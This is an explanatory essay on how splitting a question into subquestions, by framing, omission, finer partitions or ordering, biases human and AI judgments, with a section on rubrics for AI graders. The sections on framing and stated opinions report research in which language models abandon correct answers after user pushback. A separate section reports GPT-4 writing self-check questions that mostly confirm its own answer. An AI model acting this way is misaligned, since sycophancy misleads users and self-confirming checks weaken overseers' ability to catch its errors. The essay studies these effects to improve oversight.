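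The strategy misleads when the hypothesis is too narrow. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guess "numbers that go up by two" and try triples such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule is any increasing sequence, so they always hear "yes", and no triple that fits their guess could show them that it is wrong. Similarly, if every bridge with the rust pattern were unsafe, an engineer who inspected only those bridges would never learn that others were unsafe because the river had washed away their foundations.

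A decomposer who asks about cases that fit a favoured hypothesis is therefore not necessarily biased. The subquestions are a poor test when their answers would be "yes" even if the hypothesis were false, or when none of them could lead to an alternative explanation.

### Naming an answer to a language model

A question can suggest an answer by naming it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, September 2026) measured how language models respond to such questions. Its benchmark, FramingQA, has 756 cases: 294 in law, 200 in personal finance, 100 in medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. Experts decided the right answer to each case. A language model then drafted different versions of the questions, which the experts accepted or rejected. The final set has 54,756 questions.

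In one legal example, a person wants to bring a small claim against a shop chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to file it against. The right category is "courts", but it is tempting to choose "consumer". Kim and colleagues put the bias in one of three places.

- **In the question**, which asks whether this is a consumer matter.
- **In an attached premise**, which draws attention to the customer's unhappiness with the closed shop.
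- **In both**, so that the question mentions the unhappy customer and then asks whether this is a consumer matter.

Other versions name the right answer or use a negative, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?" Every version gives the model the same full description of the case.

Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models answered 55% to 62% of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, on biased multiple-choice questions. The last column shows *strict accuracy*, the share of cases in which a model answered every version of the question correctly.

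| Model | Right answer named | Wrong answer named | Wrong answer named, plus premise | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 89.5 | 29.3 | 37.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.5 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 81.6 | 47.7 | 51.9 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.4 | 34.3 | 39.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 67.3 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.9 | 27.5 | 35.2 | 4.6 |
| Mistral, 24B | 73.7 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 30.4 |
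| Phi-3, 3.8B | 79.7 | 44.0 | 46.2 | 13.0 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 70.3 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 35.2 |

Naming an answer in the question had a large effect on the small models. The smallest Gemma model was 60 points more accurate when the question named the right answer than when it named a wrong one. The gap was 34 points for the largest Gemma model. It was 50 points for the smaller Llama model and 6 for the larger one. Larger models gained less from a correct hint and lost less from a wrong one.

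Kim and colleagues also report that no model got every yes-or-no version of even one case right. This is a strict test, because each case has about 63 such versions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only about half the cases. The models answered between 52% and 61% of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly, and saying "yes" every time would have scored 50%. They may have had trouble with the negative questions regardless of which answer the questions named, so the multiple-choice results are better evidence of framing.

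Kim and colleagues conclude that a slanted question shifts accuracy sharply with or without a premise. They also conclude that a premise has an effect by itself but adds almost nothing once the question is slanted too. When only the premise was biased towards a wrong answer, the models scored between 67% and 85%, better than on neutral questions. These scores are hard to interpret, because a misleading premise should not improve accuracy. The likely reason is that the question in the published templates for these versions still names the right answer, so the test doesn't isolate the premise.

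The third and fourth columns of the table give a cleaner comparison, because the question names a wrong answer in both. Adding a premise that supports the wrong answer reduced accuracy in only one of the nine models. But the premises in the printed examples are selective details of the case, such as the customer's unhappiness, rather than false statements, so the benchmark is better evidence about the effect of emphasis than about the effect of false premises.

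These results may not carry over to frontier models. None of the nine models has more than 70 billion parameters, and each had to answer within 8 or 16 tokens (pieces of words), which left no room for reasoning. In the robot tasks, Kim and colleagues used a closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, which completed 55% of a task on average when the instructions leaned the right way and 52% when they leaned the wrong way. Frontier models may well be less sensitive, given the trend with size, but two or three sizes per family are weak evidence for extending that trend.

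### Stated opinions and frontier models

More recent evidence on frontier models concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a view the user has stated. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. In a matched control, they left out the pushback. The difference between the two conditions shows how often the pushback itself changed the answer.

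On 240 short moral stories, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control. A mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the challenge 22, while the opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5. A model that keeps its verdict under one kind of pressure may therefore change it under another. The opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were divided than on stories where they all agreed.

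Huang and Zhang also compared two wordings, much as Rugg did, by asking models either whether an action was wrong or whether it was acceptable. Without pushback, the models showed little general preference for "yes" or "no" on the moral stories. Under pushback, many shifted towards "no" on both questions, which gives opposite verdicts on the same action. A wording effect that is small on a neutral question can thus grow when the model is given someone else's opinion.

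Some of the changes were improvements. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after pushback, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received an opposing opinion, it was more likely to abandon a right answer.

A decomposer that writes "The rust looks serious to me; is the bridge unsafe?" states an opinion in the subquestion. Huang and Zhang's results suggest that such an opinion could influence even some recent models, especially if the evidence is evenly balanced. Their experiment doesn't match this case exactly, because the models saw the opinion only after they had answered, and nine of the eleven ran with little or no reasoning before replying.

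### Research questions written by the model under review

An overseer may ask an AI system for questions that help check the system's own work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether such questions help. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answer.

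The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers and relaxed the rules on how long people had to search. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

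Online research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But their experiment varied only who received the list, and all 106 people saw GPT-4's answer before they started their research, so misleading material online might also explain the rise in confidence. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI output were right 73% of the time, but that group is too small to show which explanation is right.

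The printed example, a list of questions about a Lojban translation, resembles a positive test strategy. The four questions that GPT-4 ranked highest check the meanings of words and phrases its own argument depends on. It gave low priority to the two that ask about a better translation or a missed idiom. If this is typical, people working down the list would confirm many correct details before they reached anything the answer had overlooked. One example can't establish that the pattern is typical. The results also don't show whether the list was worse because GPT-4 wrote it, since no group in the experiment received questions from another source.

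In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed a question with a language model, and half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but these participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were more often right when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison in advance.

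### False premises in an isolated context

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the models had the full description of each case, so they had grounds to reject a slanted question. An answerer that sees only its subquestion may have none. Suppose a decomposer asks, "Given that the beams have weakened since the last inspection, can the bridge carry ambulances through another winter?", but nobody measured the beams at the earlier inspection. A resident with both reports could object that there is no evidence of weakening, while someone with only the subquestion can't tell whether the premise is true.

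The answerer might sensibly reply, "If the beams have weakened, probably not." If the recombination step records this as "no", it loses the condition. The final calculation then uses the probability that the bridge is safe *given* weaker beams as the probability that the bridge is safe, so the false premise influences the conclusion although nobody asserted it as an answer.

This is an inference from how isolated contexts work, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues tested it. Kim and colleagues always supplied the case, and the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study could search the internet. A direct test would give the same subquestion to two groups, show the inspection reports to only one, and count how often each group rejected the premise. The difference would probably depend on the kind of premise. An isolated answerer can still reject a premise that conflicts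 with general knowledge, such as a claim that steel never rusts, but cannot tell that a plausible statement about this particular bridge is false.

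## How do missing parts and finer splits shift an estimate?

An omitted question is harder to object to than a slanted one, because the answerer never sees it. A resident with only the engineer's list had no particular reason to think about ambulances. Decomposers can guard against omissions with a catch-all item, such as "Is there any other reason to keep the bridge open?" Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people use such an item, and how estimates change when a list splits one item into several.

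### The car that fails to start

Engineers who assess the safety of a complex system often draw a fault tree. An unwanted event goes at the top, its possible causes branch out below it, and each cause may branch into further causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how the layout of a tree affects the estimates people make from it. Their trees had four to eight branches and covered a familiar problem, a car that fails to start.

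*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same three psychologists (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the details. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students read that the named causes "probably don't cover all possibilities", then estimated how many of every 100 delays from starting failure were due to each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

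Ignition systems still fail when their branch is cut from the diagram, so students with a pruned tree should have put those failures under "all other problems". The last column of the table shows how large that category would have been if they had put all of them there, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree. Professional mechanics later did the same task with the full tree and one of the pruned ones.

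| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

On the first pruned tree, the students answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting those three branches from the full-tree averages and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for everything else. The students' answers were 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%. Leaving out causes therefore inflated the estimates for those that remained, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% without any new evidence about batteries.

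Pruning a tree can also change the estimated total. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree gave starting failures overall a lower likelihood than people who saw the full tree did.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. The difference in their data is a little larger than that description suggests. The mechanics moved about 41% of the probability they should have moved into "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust completely.

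The target figures come from other people's estimates instead of records of real breakdowns, so they measure consistency between groups. Even with the full tree, mechanics attributed 41% of failures to the battery, while students attributed only 26% to it. The full tree may be wrong too. But the groups answered the same question about the same cars, and differences as large as those in the table are hard to explain by chance or honest disagreement about engines.

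Experts have also left out branches when lives were at stake. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Slovic and colleagues include both cases in a list of ways that experts become overconfident. If five reviewers had each assessed one of the cooling systems, they might all have answered well without having any reason to mention the cables.

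### Why people miss what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the small "other" category.

- **Availability.** People judge causes that come to mind easily to be more common. A named branch brings a cause to mind, while "all other problems" leaves people to think of causes by themselves.
- **Ambiguity.** Some faults could belong to more than one branch. A person with a pruned tree might count a corroded cable under "battery", whereas a person with the full tree might have counted it under "starting system".
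- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included all the main causes.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was. They also had people come up with causes and sort causes into branches, which let them study availability and ambiguity separately. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to judgments of likelihood, and that ambiguity makes the problem worse in some cases.

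These explanations have different consequences for an overseer. If credibility were the full explanation, people would adjust properly once they learned that the list was incomplete, since trusting a good list is reasonable. But if the missing causes do not come to mind, a warning helps people little. The students had such a warning in their instructions and still gave "other" far too little. Telling answerers that a list of subquestions may have gaps is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

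### Naming the parts of a category

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to all or some of the tree's branches had only small effects. But when they presented one branch as two, people thought the same set of faults was more important.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of such results. In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory, a judged probability belongs to a *description*. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

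P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually find more support for a category when they read a list of its parts than when they read only its name. Tversky and Koehler call the move from the name to the list "unpacking".

Suppose the engineer is judging what is most likely to delay the bridge repair. For her, "a supply problem" has 2 units of support and "something else" has 6, so she gives supply problems a probability of 2/8, or 0.25. A colleague then asks her about late steel, a missing crane or faulty bolts, which are the only supply problems that could arise. If naming them raises their support to 3, her estimate becomes 3/9, or 0.33. The colleague could instead have split "something else" into bad weather, illness among the workers, a flood and so on. If that had raised the support for "something else" from 6 to 9, her estimate for supply problems would have fallen to 2/11, or 0.18.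 Tversky and Koehler report that their experiments confirmed both effects.

The car experiment fits this formula if we count each percentage point on the full tree as one unit of support. The three causes named on the first pruned tree would then have 53.3 units in total. Students gave "all other problems" 14%, which implies about 8.7 units. The same faults had 46.8 units on the full tree, which named most of them.

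In the original theory, the support for a list of separate parts is the sum of the support for each part. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) relaxed this. If A is the same event as "A₁ or A₂", and A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true, their version requires only that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Mentioning a category's parts within one question can raise the support for that category, and asking about each part separately can raise it further. In the repair example, a single question about "late steel, a missing crane or faulty bolts" might produce 2.5 units of support, while three separate judgments would add up to 3. Most decomposition schemes ask about the parts separately, so they risk the larger increase.

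Tversky and Koehler found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. But asking for frequencies does not remove the problem with pruned lists. The students in the car study had that problem even though they were estimating how many of every 100 delays had each cause.

### When naming the parts lowers an estimate

Naming the parts does not always raise an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that people interpret the name of a category narrowly, by thinking of its most representative members. Someone who reads "death from disease" may already be thinking of cancer and heart attacks, so mentioning them adds little. The researchers compared how people judged a category when it was only named and when some of its instances were also listed, and varied how representative those instances were. Their results went against support theory's prediction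 about unpacking.

*Typical versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004), a later paper by Sloman and several colleagues, found that people's estimates could fall when a question named unusual members of a category and then added a catch-all for the rest. The unusual examples seem to draw attention away from the likely ones. A decomposer who wanted people to dismiss the risk of a supply problem could therefore ask about "a strike at the bolt factory, a stolen crane, or any other supply problem". That question still covers late steel, but people are less likely to think of it.

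The formula also implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities must add up to 1. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the total fell short, and report their own, in which it departed from 1 in both directions. They propose an extension of the theory to allow for this. An overseer cannot assume that a longer list of causes means an inflated estimate and mark it down by a fixed amount, because the shift depends on which causes the decomposer chose to name.

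### A pull towards equal shares

Judged probabilities can also shift with the number and grouping of the categories on offer, even when no category is missing. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed this effect, called partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust for what they know, but not far enough.

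This can be written as a weighted average. Let n be the number of categories on the list, and let k be how many of them the cause takes up. Let e be the probability that the evidence alone would suggest, and let λ be the weight a person puts on equal shares. Then

judged probability = λ × (k/n) + (1 − λ) × e.

Suppose the engineer's evidence supports a probability of 0.20 that late steel is the main cause of any delay, and she gives a weight of 0.3 to an equal split among the listed causes. Her estimate then depends on the list she is given.

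| The categories on the list | Equal share for steel | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Late steel; anything else | 1/2 | 0.29 |
| Late steel; weather; illness; flooding; anything else | 1/5 | 0.20 |
| Steel late from the mill; steel held up in transport; steel rejected on inspection; weather; anything else | 3/5 | 0.32 |

All three lists are complete, and the evidence about steel is the same for each. If the council had agreed to buy a reserve supply of steel when the probability exceeded 30%, it would do so only after using the third list. The second list happens to give the right answer because an equal share of five categories is also 0.20. The same share would be wrong for a cause whose real probability was 0.05 or 0.60.

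Dividing a quantity into ranges can shift an estimate, just as dividing a list of causes can. Suppose a form asks whether the repairs will cost less than 1 million, between 1 and 2 million, or more than 2 million. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.20 for more than 2 million, and the engineer gives equal shares the same weight as before, her estimate is 0.24. If the form instead has one range for everything up to 2 million and three ranges above it, her estimates for those three add up to about 0.37. Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for quantities of this kind as well as for separate events.

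In the studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, which corresponds to a lower λ. Leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, although their work includes designing such lists for others.

Fox and Clemen argue that the usual explanations of the car experiment, such as availability and ambiguity, cannot fully account for partition dependence. But a pull towards equal shares alone doesn't seem to explain the car experiment either. Each pruned tree had four categories, so an equal share was 25%. If the full-tree answers represent the evidence, "all other problems" should have fallen between 25% and the target of 44% to 61%. All three groups gave it less than 25%, so they must also have neglected the missing causes. A real list of subquestions can have both problems at once.

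The pull toward equal shares may be stronger when each subquestion is answered in an isolated context. An answerer who sees only "How likely is late steel to be the main cause of a delay?" probably thinks of two categories, late steel and everything else. The equal share is then one half, however many other causes the decomposer asks about elsewhere. If five possible causes each have a probability of 0.20, five isolated answerers with the engineer's habit would each say 0.29, and their answers would add up to 1.45.

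A clerk who noticed the impossible total could scale the answers down so that they sum to 1, but this would not always correct them. Suppose that late steel has a true probability of 0.60 and the other four causes 0.10 each. The isolated answerers say 0.57 for steel and 0.22 for each of the others. After scaling, steel gets only 0.39, whereas a single answerer with all five causes on one list would have given it 0.48. The scaled answers understate the common cause and overstate the rare ones, which matters if the council can guard against only some of them.

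### Dividing an objective changes its weight

Many decisions need judgments of importance as well as probability. In a standard method from decision analysis, people list their objectives, give each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and score every option on every objective. The total for option x is

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where wᵢ is the weight of objective i and vᵢ(x) is how well the option does on it. The list of objectives is a decomposition of the question "Which option is best?", and whoever writes it decides how finely to divide each one.

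In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people gave an objective more total weight when it was listed as several attributes than when it was listed as one. A similar effect appears when people divide money among groups of beneficiaries, but it is weaker among people with stronger preferences.

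Suppose the town is comparing two bridge designs on cost, appearance and safety, and that after careful thought the council would give safety a weight of 0.40. If equal shares have the same influence as before, safety gets a weight of 0.38 when it is one of three items. If the list splits safety into heavy loads, floods and pedestrians, it makes up three of five items and gets 0.46. Suppose also that one design scores 0.4 higher than the other on safety and 0.3 lower on both cost and appearance. That design wins if safety's weight is above about 0.43, so the council would reject it using the three-item list and build it using the five-item list.

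The long list is harder to call wrong here than in the late steel case. Reading about floods and pedestrians might remind councillors of things they do care about, so 0.46 could be the better weight. After enough repairs, the town would learn how often steel arrives late, but it won't learn from any later event how much safety ought to count. The council can still check whether its weights change when someone rewrites the list. If they do, at least one set of weights does not express its considered view.

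### Rubrics for AI graders

Developers now score many AI systems using splits of this kind. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, usually with points for each, and an AI grader often decides which criteria an answer meets. Rubrics are appealing because, as *Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026) explains, a grader needs a lot of skill to combine everything into one number and leaves little record of its reasons, whereas a yes-or-no verdict on one small criterion is easier to get. Some methods start from a coarse rubric and repeatedly split its criteria into finer ones.

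Under some scoring rules, splitting a criterion gives it more weight, as it did with the question about inconvenience to residents in the bridge example. Malaquias describes InfoBench, a benchmark that breaks an instruction into pass-or-fail requirements and uses the share of requirements met as the score. If one of five requirements concerned safety and someone split it into three, safety's share of the score would rise from one fifth to three sevenths. The splitting method that *Prosa* builds on includes a step that removes overlapping criteria, but it might keep all three safety requirements, since they need not overlap.

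Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used rubrics for medical conversations to test a different effect of splitting. Some criteria bundle several requirements, such as an instruction to mention "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini rewrote each bundle as separate criteria and divided its points equally among them. They kept the answers, the grader and the other criteria the same.

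The effect of splitting a criterion should depend on how it bundles its parts. Suppose a 6-point criterion with three parts is split into three 2-point criteria. If the original requires at least one part, an answer with exactly one part drops from 6 points to 2. If it requires all three, an answer with two parts rises from 0 points to 4. The direction reverses when the criterion is a penalty, so an answer that makes one of three listed mistakes loses 6 points before the split and only 2 after it.

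The scores moved as predicted on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. In conversations that contained an "at least one of" bundle, splitting it lowered the score by about 8 percentage points in two of the runs and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 was the grader. In conversations that contained an "all of" bundle, splitting it raised the score by 18.9 points. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient, both scores would have moved in the same direction.

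Over the whole benchmark, the changes were much smaller. Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle and had two AI graders mark answers from six models. Average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same, so the split would not matter to someone who only wants to know which model is better. It can matter more when there is a fixed pass mark. With one of the graders, the two best models scored 54.2% and 53.3% on the original rubric, and 51.7% and 51.2% after the split, so with a pass mark of 52%, both would have passed before the split and neither after it.

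The direction of the effect also varied between benchmarks. On MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one of" bundles were penalties, splitting raised scores in seven of the eight combinations of model and grader. On a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, splitting changed scores by less than one point. This result is less certain because an automatic rule found the bundles. Two AI models checked a sample of the rule's splits, and one accepted 73% while the other accepted 27%.

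Dixit and Hosseini note that a change in the score does not show that the original rubric was wrong. A physician who wrote "at least one of" may have meant exactly that, because one good piece of advice can be enough for the patient. Splitting the criterion into three then loses the word "or", and an answer that gives one piece of advice, as the physician asked, gets only a third of the points. The mistake is in how the scores are recombined, much as it was when the court averaged its answers before multiplying them.

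The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether AI graders, as people tend to, give more weight to whatever a list divides finely. Dixit and Hosseini kept the total points for each bundle fixed, so splitting a topic couldn't give it more weight. AI graders also agreed closely with one another about whether an answer met a given criterion. To test for the human effect, a researcher could let the AI grader choose the weights, once with safety as a single item and once with it split into three.

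*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) summarises several other studies that changed rubrics and compared AI graders with human ones. Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that agreement with people tended to improve when the grader judged each criterion in a separate call, and to get worse as rubrics became more complex. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Sharma and colleagues found that agreement fell when a language model added to the criteria. Adding criteria evidently doesn't always help, and it is not yet safe to rely on an AI system to fill the gaps in a human list. Agreement among graders isn't very reassuring either. According to the full title of *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI graders agree more with each other but no more with people.

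Omission may be the bigger problem for rubrics. Dixit and Hosseini had five AI models look for requirements that a conversation implied but its rubric left out, and a majority of the models found at least one in 89% of conversations. The true figure might be much lower, because the models often disagreed about which rubrics had which faults, and a strict reader can always think of something to add. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes two common ways to use an AI grader, showing it either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Both return one verdict for each listed criterion, so a requirement left out of the rubric doesn't affect the score unless the rubric has a catch-all line. The students with the pruned trees had such a line, "all other problems", and put 14% or more on it.

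## Does the order of the subquestions change the conclusion?

Someone who splits a question without leaving anything out still has to put the subquestions in some order, and that order can affect the conclusion in three ways. An earlier question can remind people of something that affects how they answer a later one. People can also feel pressure to make their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. Finally, if a group treats its earlier decisions as settled, those decisions can limit what it can decide later, even when nobody has changed their mind. Survey researchers have studied the first two effects since the 1940s, while work on the third comes from voting theory.

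### Reminders from earlier questions

In a December 2008 US poll, 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among people who had just answered a question about George W. Bush's performance as president, the figure was 88%, according to *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*. The question about Bush contained no new facts, but it probably made people think of him when they judged the state of the country.

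An earlier question can also lower support for something. In a 1979 experiment reported in Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), 61% of respondents who were asked this first said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. When the question followed one about a pregnancy with a likely serious birth defect, 48% agreed. More than 80% supported legal abortion in the case of a defect, whichever question came first. Perhaps not wanting more children seemed a weaker reason by comparison, or perhaps people took the second question to exclude the cases they had just approved.

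Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates (*Priming and Communication*, 1988). When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. The usual explanation is that the students judged their whole lives partly by what they had just been thinking about.

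Schwarz, Strack and Mai found a similar pattern in 1991 with questions about marriage and life satisfaction. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the life satisfaction question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. With the marriage question first, the correlation fell to 0.18 when an introduction told people that both questions were coming. These people seem to have taken the life satisfaction question to be about the rest of their lives, since they had already covered their marriage.

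Later studies have generally not found effects this large. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the marriage study with several thousand people, using a question about relationships, and found a slightly weaker correlation when the specific question came first. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled such studies in 2005 and found that order usually made little difference to judgments of life satisfaction. The dating result is therefore a poor guide to how much a reminder usually shifts an answer.

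### Pressure from earlier answers

The evidence for consistency pressure is stronger. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. Only 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. Most people had just claimed this freedom for their own side, and it would have looked unfair to deny it to the other. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller difference, 55% against 75%. Klein and colleagues also replicated the effect in their 2014 study.

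Answering an intermediate question can change a decision even when nobody's sense of fairness is involved. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe an experiment in which people looked at pictures of faces and decided whether to "attack" or "withdraw". They had learned in training how facial features related to two groups, "good guys" and "bad guys". For faces that were more likely to be bad guys, people attacked 69% of the time when that was their only decision. This rate changed when they first had to say which group the face belonged to.

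| Group chosen | How often people chose it | How often they then attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Good guy | 17% | 41% |
| Bad guy | 83% | 63% |

People who first decided which group a face belonged to attacked 59% of the time overall (0.17 × 0.41 + 0.83 × 0.63), ten percentage points less often than people who skipped the first question. Even when they decided the face was a bad guy, they attacked less often than people who skipped the question. A coherent reasoner's probabilities would not change like this, since the two groups cover every case. Someone who splits a decision into "Which group is this?" and then "What should we do?" can therefore reach a different decision than if they had asked only the second question.

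Survey experiments have trouble showing whether an earlier question affects a later answer by reminding people of something or by making them want to be consistent. Randomly reversing the order changes both what people have been thinking about and what they have already said, and researchers can't randomly assign people's sincere answers to separate the two effects.

### Four patterns in Gallup polls

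*Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) classifies order effects by how the approval rates for two similar questions change when each question is asked second instead of first. The rates move closer together in a *consistency* effect and further apart in a *contrast* effect. Both rates rise in an *additive* effect, and both fall in a *subtractive* effect. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the detailed results of Moore's four Gallup polls, leaving out people who gave no clear answer.

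| Pattern | Statement | Agreed when it came first | Agreed when it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Bill Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| | Al Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Newt Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| | Bob Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 42% | 54% |
| | Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
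| Subtractive | Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
| | Joe Jackson should be eligible | 48% | 36% |

The four patterns describe how the answers changed, but not why. For example, a reminder could have produced the contrast between Gingrich and Dole, if thinking about one man made the other look different. Whoever splits a question also can't predict the direction of the change from the form of the subquestions. Both pairs of questions were about the honesty of two politicians, but the gap narrowed between Clinton and Gore and widened between Gingrich and Dole.

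### The QQ equality

Behind these varied patterns there is a surprising regularity. Ask one group question A and then B, and another group B and then A. According to the *QQ equality* (short for "quantum question"), the share of people who answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other should be the same in both groups:

P(answers differ, A first) = P(answers differ, B first).

The poll on Clinton and Gore fits almost exactly. The table converts the proportions in Wang and Busemeyer's paper back into numbers of people.

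| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 (49.0%) | 243 (56.3%) |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 20 (4.5%) | 11 (2.5%) |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 79 (17.7%) | 86 (19.9%) |
| No to both | 129 (28.9%) | 92 (21.3%) |
| **Different answers, total** | **99 (22.1%)** | **97 (22.5%)** |

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments and found strong support for it. If the equality holds, a change of order that makes "yes to A, no to B" more common must make "no to A, yes to B" less common by the same amount. Across the 70 surveys, the correlation between these two changes was −0.82.

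Order can still change the conclusion when the equality holds. The equality fixes only the total share of people who give different answers to the two questions, so people can still move from "no to both" to "yes to both", as many apparently did in the Gallup poll. Suppose an overseer accepted a claim only if most people said yes to both of its parts. With the numbers above, the overseer would reject the claim when the Clinton question came first and accept it when the Gore question did.

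The equality failed in the baseball poll, where 34% of people gave different answers to the two questions when the Rose question came first and 19% did when the Jackson question came first. Interviewers had read out some background before each question, including that Rose faced charges of gambling on baseball. Wang and Busemeyer expected this failure because they derive the equality by assuming that only the previous answer changes the context. The news service Inside Science reported that the equality also failed in a survey that put a third question between the two. Subquestions in a decomposition often come with background and seldom come in isolated pairs, so the equality offers little reassurance about them.

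### What the equality implies about the mechanism

Wang and Busemeyer predicted the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory. In their model, an arrow represents a person's belief, and each question has two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no". Answering moves the arrow onto one of the axes, and the person judges the next question from there. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Because the axes of different questions point in different directions, the order of the questions affects the probabilities, but the geometry keeps the total probability of answering the two questions differently the same in both orders. Busemeyer and Wang say they use the theory only as a mathematical tool and are not concerned with whether the brain is a quantum computer.

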